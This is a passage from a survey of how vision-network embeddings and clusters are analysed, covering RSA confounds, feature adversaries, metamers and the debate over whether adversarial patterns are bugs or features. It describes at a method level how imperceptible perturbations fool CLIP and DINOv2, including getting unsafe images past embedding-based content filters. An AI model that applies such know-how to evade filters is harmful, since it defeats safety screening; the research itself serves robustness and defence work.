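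Changing an embedding and watching the output is a better test of whether the network uses a feature, but researchers usually choose what to change by looking at clusters or principal components, so features that don't appear there go untested. A large change to one feature can also hide the effect of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, so that any behaviour the known features can't explain points to a missing one. They consider the usual analyses incomplete but not useless, since the features with high variance do affect the output.

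Clusters can therefore mislead in two ways. If the next layer of the cow-and-camel encoder used only the animal number, the clusters would still follow the ground, even though the ground had no effect on the output. And the network might recognise cows even if there were no cow cluster. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system can use information that no ordinary analysis of its internal states would reveal. Lampinen and colleagues note that this is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why neural networks end up with more readable representations.

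### Comparing two systems by their distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances to compare two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan et al., 2025) divides it into four steps.

1. Estimate each system's response to every image, such as an embedding or the activity of a brain region.
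2. For each system, make a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of images.
3. Compare the two tables, typically by correlating their entries.
4. Estimate the uncertainty of the result.

With 92 images, each table has 92 × 91/2 = 4,186 distances, one for each pair of images. RSA is popular for comparing networks with brains because it doesn't require matching the units in one system to those in the other.

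RSA has the same problem as variance. Network A is the encoder above, with a = 3 for the ground and b = 1 for the animal. Network B swaps the two scales, and network C computes only the ground. The table gives the squared distances between images in each network.

| Two photographs differ in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal only | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| ground only | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| both | 40 | 40 | 36 |

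A and B compute the same two features, yet their correlation is −0.32, while A's correlation with C is 0.99 even though C can't distinguish cows from camels.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

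Two individuals may compute the same thing in ways that don't match, as the networks trained on hard features did. Neuroscientists often treat the agreement between individuals as the highest score a model could reach. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model could then reach that score without computing the same thing at all.

### The mimic effect

Confounders in the images can also produce a high RSA score. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that responds only to how shiny things are and another that responds only to their shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are alike in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both, so the two systems' tables of distances agree. They call this a mimic effect. It occurs when the confounding property varies with category and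 the distances between categories are similar for both properties.

To test this in real networks, Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained others on copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category, with one position for airplanes, another for ships, and so on. The networks trained with these pixels classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance when it was absent. The ordinary network was unaffected by the pixel.

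In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. On images with the pixels, the RSA score between a network trained this way and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated or opposite to the ordinary network's distances. On images without the pixels, all the scores were low. The researchers scored only the five images per category with the most typical responses, which probably made the categories look more distinct than they are.

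They then compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They used 3,200 images from eight categories and replaced the single pixel with a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. When the distances between patches followed those in the brain recordings, networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images did.

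These two experiments fitted the confounder to the system it was meant to imitate, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The monkeys had also seen the pictures without patches. The third experiment is more worrying because the researchers placed the pixels without using brain data. For 910 images of bodies, faces and objects, they put the pixels for living things close together and those for faces closer still. On the 92 test images, the resulting networks matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as an ordinarily trained network did. The score was significantly lower with random pixel positions.

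Real properties could follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats probably resemble each other more than they resemble airplanes in colour and texture as well as shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". Their evidence shows that this mistake is possible and perhaps plausible, but not that it is probable, because they planted the confounders and, as they acknowledge, did not establish that natural confounders explain any published score. Their later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such confounders likely exist in the datasets researchers use.

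The score also depends on the choice of images, which Dujmović and colleagues call a modulation effect. For example, one system might compare inputs by Euclidean distance and another by angle. Two groups of inputs centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart in both systems. Groups centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8) are just as far apart by Euclidean distance, but they lie in the same direction, so the two systems give different results.

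Other ways of comparing networks with brains have similar problems. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) makes the same criticism of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict brain activity.

### Better statistics and better images

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives a good reason to pay attention to distances. If noise is equal in all directions, the full table of distances captures what information any linear readout could obtain. When there is noise, a signal's variance also affects how reliably it can be read. If a brain signals a cow as 1 and a camel as −1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a readout will be wrong about 16% of the time. With signals of 3 and −3, the error falls to about 0.1%. Most trained networks have no such noise when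 they run, so a later layer can read the small signal just as reliably as the large one. High variance may therefore be better evidence of importance in a brain than in an image network.

Modern RSA also deals with noise more carefully than earlier versions did. Noise makes distances too large on average, so even two identical responses seem to differ. van den Bosch and colleagues describe cross-validated distances, which remove this bias by using separate measurements. If u₁ and u₂ are two measurements of the response to one image, and v₁ and v₂ of the response to another, the estimate is

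d² = (u₁ − v₁) · (u₂ − v₂),

where independent noise cancels on average. They also recommend bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the images and the subjects to find out how much the score varies.

Such methods can identify the right system in some settings. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) cites work by Schütt and colleagues in which RSA distinguished cortical areas in realistic data. It also describes tests on noiseless simulated data, in which CKA, a related measure, ranked the true model highest when it was among the candidates. When the true model was not among them, as is always the case in brain research, CKA was poor at telling whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer.

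None of these statistics removes a confounder from the images. If every balloon in the collection is shiny, every resample will contain only shiny balloons. Dujmović and colleagues stress that their criticism concerns the conclusions people draw from RSA, not the method itself, and they recommend several changes in practice:

- Compare systems on a wider range of datasets, sampled in different ways.
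- Run controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, and include images on which competing models make different predictions.
- Use other methods alongside RSA.
- Say that the score measures how similar two patterns of distances are, and avoid general claims that two systems are similar.

They also suggest comparing a system with a table built from a specific hypothesis, such as a table of brightness differences between the images, instead of with another system that nobody fully understands. Regression on several such tables can estimate what each property contributes. This works only if the properties vary separately, so separating shape from shine would require adding matte balloons and shiny dog figurines to the collection.

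## Can an imperceptible change move an image into another cluster?

Adversarial perturbations can move an image into almost any cluster without visibly changing it, and they work on current encoders as well as older ones. They usually target one image and one network, whereas confounders such as pasture, logos and JPEG settings affect many photographs at once without anyone having to target a particular network.

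### Copying another image's embedding

The first such perturbations, by Szegedy and colleagues, only had to change the label a network gives an image. Each label covers a large region of the embedding space, so an image can cross into that region and still lie far from the label's typical images. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tried the harder task of altering an image so that its embedding matched that of a chosen, different image. They called the results feature adversaries.

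Their method takes a source image Iₛ, which people should still see afterwards, and a guide image I_g, whose embedding the altered image should copy. With φ(I) for the embedding of image I, the task is to find the image I that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖²,

while no colour value in any pixel differs from the source by more than 10 of 255 levels. An optimisation program works out how each pixel affects the distance and adjusts all the pixels step by step within that limit. The altered images looked like their sources, and Sabour and colleagues found none in which the guide was visible.

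Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, and its last layer before the output, which gives 4,096 numbers. For 100 random pairs of images, Caffenet never gave the altered image its source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave the guide's class in 97–100% of cases.

In embedding space, the altered image was on average 12% as far from the guide as the source was. Only 8% of altered images stayed closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class. Sabour and colleagues also compared the three nearest neighbours of the altered image with those of the guide, excluding the guide itself. All three matched in 71% of cases for Caffenet and in up to 91% for other networks. So a photograph of a car, altered to match the embedding of a dog photograph, usually has the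 same dogs as its nearest neighbours as the dog photograph does.

### Does the embedding look unusual?

A forged embedding might still differ detectably from real ones. Sabour and colleagues looked for such differences with two tests, which both start from the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and use 15 of them as reference points.

The first test fits a Gaussian to the reference points with probabilistic PCA, then shifts its centre to the guide. It then measures how likely the altered image's embedding is under this model. For comparison, it does the same for the five remaining close neighbours and for the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th.

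The second test does not assume any particular shape. It compares the directions in which the reference points x₁, …, x₁₅ lie when measured from the guide g and from another point z:

Ω(z, g) = (1/15) Σ cos(xᵢ − z, xᵢ − g).

Suppose the guide is at (0, 0) and has two reference neighbours, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The neighbours lie in nearly opposite directions from a point at (0, 0.1), so Ω is about 0.995. They lie in much the same direction from a point at (0, 3), so Ω drops to 0.32.

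The altered images looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood by both measures. Both scores are highest at the guide itself, so an embedding very close to the guide will pass almost automatically. But the older label-changing images did not pass a similar version of the first test, even with the Gaussian centred on their own nearest neighbour. In Caffenet's last layer before the output, 39% of the units active in either a label-changing image or its source were active in both, compared with 12% for feature adversaries.

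Anyone who studies clusters through the embeddings alone would find nothing odd about the altered car among the dogs. They would notice it only by looking at the picture, and even then it would look like an ordinary clustering mistake.

### How a faint change adds up

An image contains far more numbers than its embedding. Suppose an encoder computes a single number from a photograph with 10,000 pixels. A cow adds 3 to that number and a camel subtracts 3. Brightening a pixel by one level also adds 0.0006 at some pixels and subtracts 0.0006 at the others, in a fixed pattern that looks like noise.

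If random grain changes each pixel by about 2 levels, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.0006 × 2 × √10,000 = 0.12. But if every pixel changes by one level in whichever direction lowers the total, the total drops by 0.0006 × 10,000 = 6. This moves the cow from 3 to −3, which puts it among the camels.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, measured how much the effect of a pixel change depends on its direction. They used a large CLIP-type encoder, which turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. A change in a direction chosen by their optimisation moved the embedding about 100 times as far as an equally large change in a random direction, and about 10,000 times as far as one in a direction that hardly affects the embedding. Using unnoticeable changes in the optimised directions,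 they gave photographs of cats the embeddings of a dog, a racing car and a zebra.

In a real network, the effect of each pixel changes as the image changes, unlike in the cow example, where it is fixed. The program therefore has to keep recalculating these effects. When Sabour and colleagues instead optimised against a linear approximation of Caffenet around the source image, the altered images remained at least 80% as far from the guide as they were at the start.

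### Current encoders

Encoders have improved greatly since Caffenet, but their embeddings are no harder to move. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) tests whether encoders place a reference picture closer to whichever of two candidates people find more similar to it. DINO, a self-supervised encoder, got 90.2% of the trials right, and a large CLIP model got 81.7%. Adversarial changes of at most 4 of 255 levels to the reference picture's pixel values reduced these scores to 1.1% and 0.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the changes reliably reversed which candidate was closer.

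Croce and colleagues point to a practical risk for content filters that compare each new image with known unsafe ones in an embedding space. In their test, accuracy with ordinary CLIP embeddings fell from above 90% to below 40% when they altered unsafe images by up to 8 levels so that the filter would classify them as safe.

Pushing an embedding away from its starting point, without choosing a destination, is even simpler. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* by minimising the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings in 50 steps. The typical change was about 2.5 levels per colour value. They tested DINOv2, DINO's successor, on finding other photographs of the same Oxford building. On the easy searches, mean average precision (where 100 is perfect) fell from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest version and from 85.2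 to 7.4 for the largest. CLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet-style categories fell from 56% to 0.03%.

These perturbations mostly work only on the network they were computed for. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer to other encoders was rare and inconsistent, even between different sizes of the same encoder. Retraining all of DINOv2 on ImageNet labels also removed most of the effect, raising classification accuracy on images altered for the original encoder from 0.2% to 92.4%. In 2016, Sabour and colleagues had found slightly more transfer. Other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. So if an image falls in the dog cluster in one encoder and the car cluster in several others, there is reason to suspect a perturbation.

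Two more recent papers suggest that altering an image can leave signs in its embedding after all. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed CLIP embeddings of images altered to fool other classifiers. The alterations shifted the embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, partly towards captions such as "An image with noise". A simple detector based on this shift had an AUC of 0.94 for one common attack, but only about 0.66 for two attacks that keep the change as small as possible (guessing would score 0.5).

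But none of those perturbations targeted CLIP. If an attacker perturbs an image so that its CLIP embedding exactly matches a clean photograph's, any detector that uses only this embedding must give both images the same score.

A detector can do better by also changing the image slightly and measuring how far the embedding moves. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), images altered to make CLIP misclassify them are "falsely stable", meaning that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than those of clean images. It is unclear whether this also holds for images altered to copy the embedding of a chosen guide image, or whether an attacker who knew about the test could avoid it.

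### Different pictures with the same embedding

A feature adversary looks the same as its source but has a different embedding, one nearly identical to that of its guide, which looks completely different. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) concentrated on how images that look so different can have nearly the same embedding. A network is invariant to a change if its response stays the same, and they call the invariance excessive when the change would alter what a person says the image depicts.

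The experiment used a network that can run backwards, so its last layer, which has as many numbers as the image, keeps all of the image's information. The first 1,000 of those numbers are the scores for ImageNet's categories, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as ResNet-18's.

1. Take the 1,000 scores from one photograph.
2. Take all the remaining numbers from another photograph.
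3. Run the network backwards to get the image that has this combination.

The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results when they applied Sabour and colleagues' method to an ordinary ResNet-152, though the scores were only approximately equal.

In a network that can run backwards, two different images can never match on the whole last layer, only on the 1,000 numbers that the classifier uses. Whether they count as having the same embedding therefore depends on which numbers are compared. The numbers the classifier ignores also contained plenty of information about the category, since a second classifier trained on them performed better than the network's own output.

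Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard method of training with labels. It rewards a network only for getting the label right, so once a few features are enough for that, training does not encourage the network to use the others. In one of their tests, the position of a single added pixel indicated which handwritten digit an image showed. Ordinary networks made no errors in training, but a ResNet was wrong 74% of the time without the pixel. Additional training that removed category information from the ignored numbers lowered the reversible network's error on this test from 57% to 35%.

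### Images that look like noise

If label training fully explained the problem, self-supervised encoders should not have it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested both label-trained and self-supervised encoders in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same response as a natural image at some layer of a network.

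Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's responses at the chosen layer matched its responses to a photograph. They kept an image only if the match was far closer than that between random pairs of photographs and the network gave the image the same label as the photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories.

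People recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photograph. Recognition declined in later layers and was close to chance in the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten label-trained vision networks in the main experiments, and the self-supervised networks gave similar results. Training on stylised images did not help, so a preference for texture can't be the whole explanation. When Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and maximised the similarity of its CLIP embedding to a photograph's, they also got a noisy pattern.

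A noise image can thus have almost the same embedding as a photograph of a dog. This does not show that the network really detects noise, because the result depends partly on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes another search method that does not follow gradients. In the late layers of ordinary networks, it found images that were farther from the original photograph than metamers are, yet other networks recognised them much more often than metamers.

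Much of the effect is also specific to individual networks. When Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the others, the other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Metamers that other networks could recognise tended to be recognisable to people too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that an image optimised to match a photograph in several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even for late layers. Requiring a match in several networks seems to rule out most of the noise.

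In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured how well such matches carry over between networks. They used 80 vision networks from 15 families to predict people's brain activity in two visual areas, then made images that preserved the predictions of every network in one family. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs, the error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. The study compared predicted brain responses rather than embeddings, but its results are also consistent with networks sharing only some of their invariances.

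Feather and colleagues' data are evidence that vulnerability to adversarial perturbations and excessive invariance are separate failures, although the title of Jacobsen and colleagues' paper treats them as one. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial perturbations about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often than those of the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a network to resist small perturbations can even increase its excessive invariance, although Feather and colleagues found that such training made metamers easier to recognise.

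### What follows for ordinary photographs

A dog cluster can form because of the dogs even if noise can fall in it and an invisible change can move a car into it. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the animal accounts for 99.8% of the variance between ordinary photographs, and the noise-like pattern accounts for the rest. The cows and camels therefore form separate clusters because of the animals. An attacker can still move any cow image into the camel cluster, because the attack uses a combination of pixel changes that almost never occurs by accident.

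If each of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values can change by up to 10 levels in either direction, each can take up to 21 values, and the number of possible altered versions has almost 200,000 digits. The search selects from all of these versions. Finding a successful perturbation shows that at least one has the wrong embedding, but not how common such versions are.

The difference is large in practice. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the smallest DINOv2 model and tested it on images they had changed in various ways.

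| Change to the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3 |
| Greyscale | 96.3 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 95.8 |
| Strong blur | 94.5 |
| Shrinking to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 |
| Turning upside down | 87.9 |
| Perturbation aimed at the embedding | 7.9 |

The nearly invisible perturbation lowers accuracy far more than blurring or shrinking, which are easy to see. These results measure accuracy rather than distance between representations, but *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's representations directly for 100 ImageNet photographs and found that even considerably blurred or low-resolution versions stayed close to the originals.

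Sabour and colleagues' tests on untrained networks give an even better reason not to treat vulnerability as evidence against semantic clusters. They gave Caffenet random weights and repeated the attack. With one kind of random weights, the altered image again ended up at 12% of the original distance from the guide, and with another kind at 26%. Lowe and colleagues' scores for an untrained ResNet-50 show that an untrained network's clusters have almost nothing to do with ImageNet's categories. If the attack works about as well on meaningless clusters as on good ones, we can't use its success to tell which kind a network has.

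The attacks confirm that visible content doesn't fully determine an image's cluster, which limits what anyone can infer from an image's position. It is reasonable to infer that a photograph in the dog cluster shows a dog if it comes from the same kind of source as the photographs that formed the cluster. The inference fails if someone had a reason to alter the image, for example to get past a content filter, or if the image came from a search through the network's responses.

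If the exploited patterns correlate with the category, they could also affect the clusters of untouched photographs. In the cow example, the pattern was unrelated to the animal. Suppose instead that the pixels of cow photographs lean towards the pattern by a tenth of a level on average, and those of camel photographs lean away from it by the same amount. Nobody could see this, but it would move the clusters from 3 and −3 to 3.6 and −3.6, and a sixth of the distance between them would come from the pattern. A successful attack shows that an encoder responds to such a pattern, but not whether the pattern correlates with the category in ordinary photographs.

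## Are the patterns that fool networks real features of the data?

A perturbation that moves a cow photograph into the camel cluster may exploit a quirk of one trained network, or it may add a faint pattern found in real camel photographs. Researchers call the quirk a bug and the pattern a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced much of networks' vulnerability to real patterns in the data, and researchers have since debated how much bugs and features each contribute.

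### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two categories, the label y is 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. The product is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the feature predicts the category.

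A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is a perturbation from an allowed set, such as all changes up to a certain size, and the minimum picks the most harmful one for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even for γ = 0, so it predicts the category in ordinary images, but perturbations can reverse the prediction.

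The example with 10,000 pixels has one feature of each kind if cow photographs contain the faint pattern at a strength of a tenth of a level and camel photographs contain its reverse at the same strength. The animal is a robust feature because faint changes don't alter it. The pattern adds 0.6 to a cow's number and subtracts 0.6 from a camel's, give or take 0.12 for random grain. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. But changing every pixel by one level can shift the pattern's contribution by 6, which lowers the average in the second formula to −8.8.

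In ordinary label training, such a pattern is worth as much as ears or a tail if it predicts the label equally well.

### Two rebuilt training sets

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images in two ways. The first was meant to keep only robust features.

1. Train a network adversarially, which means on perturbed images, so that small perturbations have much less effect on its output.
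2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image's pixels over 1,000 steps until the adversarially trained network gives it nearly the same embedding as the original image.
4. Give the result the original image's label, and train a new network on all the results in the ordinary way.

Step 3 uses the same kind of search that produces feature adversaries, but without a tight limit on the pixel changes. The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it can't predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one.

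The table gives accuracy in per cent on the normal test images, before and after attacks of two sizes. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack spread evenly over an image would change each colour value by about 1.2 levels out of 255 at the smaller size and 2.3 at the larger.

| Training | No attack | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
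| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training produced a fairly resistant network once the images had lost most of their fragile patterns, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. The control images in the last row tend to look like their starting images, so one labeled "dog" may well show a ship. More surprisingly, a network trained only on these images still classified 87.7% of normal photographs correctly.

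The second rebuilt training set limits the changes to faint perturbations.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new category for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every category one place along the list, so that all cats become deer and all dogs become frogs.
3. Perturb the image by at most 0.5 so that the network assigns it to the new category.
4. Label the image with the new category, and train a new network from scratch on the result.
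5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, this training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new categories were random, and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%. On nine broad categories from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

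The random version has a weakness, because a perturbation towards "deer" can add a trace of robust deer features, such as a slight shift in colour, and a new network could learn from those. To measure this leakage, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal test images. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%; the 88% that Goh compares his result with is the ImageNet figure. A more powerful classifier might have found more leakage.

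With the fixed rule, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected, because the visible content in that version points to the wrong answer, and a network that learned from it would call real cats "deer". The new network made this kind of mistake on only 16.2% of test images and got 43.7% right. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network got 5.8% right and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. The fixed-rule result therefore seems to depend on fragile patterns that ordinary networks respond to, and it is the best evidence that such patterns really predict categories.

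### What this implies for clusters

Images of one category may lie close together partly because of patterns that people can't see. A deer cluster could be perfectly pure, with a deer in all 50 images of a random sample, even if the images cluster partly because of a faint regularity in their pixels. It would be true that the cluster contains deer, but only partly true that the images cluster because they show deer.

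Such a pattern is a confounder because changing it would not change the correct label; a deer with a faint perturbation is still a deer. But unlike pasture or a hospital's label, it might persist even in a more varied set of photographs. If the pattern comes from the animal's own fur, it will be there against any background.

It is unclear how much of the distance between clusters these patterns explain. Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy, and a feature can support accurate classification while contributing little to distances, as the hard features did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. The 43.7% accuracy also comes from a network whose training images paired fragile patterns with misleading visible content. An ordinary network trains on images where the two agree, and it may rely on the fragile patterns more or less than that network did.

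### Perturbations that carry no feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations teach a new network nothing useful. He trained a target ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design from different random starts. Then he searched for perturbations that make the target misclassify an image while the other ten still classify it correctly. A pattern that really predicts a category such as deer should affect all eleven networks, so this search avoids such patterns.

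Nakkiran compared these perturbations with those from the standard search, allowing changes of up to 8 levels. Both kinds fooled the target almost every time. The table shows, as percentages, how often each kind also made a freshly trained network choose the same wrong category, and the results when he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with each.

| | Standard search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
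| Fools the target | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Also fools a new network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Trained on the perturbed images: correct label | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Trained on the perturbed images: shifted label | 40.4 | 75.9 |

After training on Nakkiran's perturbed images, the new network called cats "deer", as it would have without the perturbations. So these perturbations contain no pattern that helps with normal images. Standard perturbations also did worse here than in the original experiment, and the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. Nakkiran used a different network and measured the size of a change differently. When size was measured as Ilyas and colleagues did, but with a limit five times as large, the network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

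Networks can also be vulnerable when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels seems to have caused the vulnerability.

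Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For example, one could add to furriness a term that is zero for every natural image but changes wildly when someone alters a few pixels. The sum predicts the category as well as furriness does, but it is fragile. Any robust feature can be made fragile this way, so by the definition every dataset has non-robust features. This objection to the definition seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments. If a perturbation altered only the added term, the furriness in the fixed-rule images would still point to the wrong category, and a network trained on them would fail on normal images, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that it doesn't.

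Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing bugs would not be enough, because perturbations can also use real features. They say they never meant to claim that perturbations can't be bugs. They accept Nakkiran's examples and add that these support a link between features and transfer, because perturbations that don't fool other networks also don't teach them anything.

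### How many are bugs?

If both kinds exist, it would be useful to know how common each is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) sort individual perturbations by how well they transfer to other networks. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design and data but different random starts. They measure how much the perturbation changes the four networks' average predictions, then divide that by the typical difference in predictions between clean images from the original and new categories. A score near 1 means that the perturbation shifts the other networks' predictions about as much as swapping the image for a real member of the new category would, while a score near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network.

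They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored only the perturbations that worked.

| Largest change, in levels | Accuracy left (%) | Perturbations scoring below 0.10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks mostly find bugs and stronger ones mostly manipulate features, though they expect a continuum between the two. The exact shares depend on the threshold. At 0.01 instead of 0.10, only 23.1% of the weakest perturbations would count as bugs. Scores are also hard to compare across perturbation sizes, because a very small perturbation might manipulate a real feature, but too little to affect four networks whose boundaries happen to be slightly further away.

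Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of perturbation have different causes. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations with Nakkiran's method, then slightly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as in training. The network then put 85.7% of the images back in their original category. Standard perturbations of the same size still fooled the network 95.1% of the time after these changes.

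Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights have little effect, reduced the share of bugs among the weakest perturbations from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average size of a perturbation that manipulates real features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This suggests that bugs are not just weak versions of features, since sharpness-aware minimisation affected one and not the other.

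### Useful to which networks?

All of these experiments train networks with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether other kinds of training can also learn from non-robust features. They rebuilt one set of images with an ordinary label-trained network, as in the last row of the first table, and another with an adversarially trained network. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden parts of the image, and by removing noise as diffusion models do. They measured what each network had learned with a linear classifier, and divided the classifier's accuracy by its accuracy for the same kind of network trained on natural images.

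On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, images rebuilt from non-robust features reached 0.645 of the natural accuracy with label training, but only 0.141 with diffusion training and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Images rebuilt from robust features reached 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 respectively. Li and colleagues summarise each type of feature by its worst result over the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

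They also found that perturbations transferred well between label-trained networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This fits Pulfer and colleagues' finding that perturbations rarely transfer between the large general-purpose encoders.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training, not real features. The results support the claim that they work for one way of training more than the claim that they aren't real. In the rebuilt images, the visible content comes from a random starting image and is unrelated to the label. A contrastive network can match crops by the visible content alone, so training does little to make it learn the faint pattern, however well the pattern predicts the label. The low scores therefore show that other training methods don't pick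 up these patterns from such images, but they don't settle whether natural photographs contain the patterns.

Faint patterns that affect clusters in a label-trained network probably matter less in a self-supervised one. Self-supervised encoders may still have fragile patterns of their own, since attacks work on them just as well and Li and colleagues found that non-robust features extracted from them did not transfer to other training methods either.

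### Fragile parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) offers a more reassuring account of these patterns. A non-robust feature could respond to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. This texture predicts "dog" well, but because it is small, a faint change can remove or imitate it. A non-robust feature could also respond to a dataset artefact that has nothing to do with the animal.

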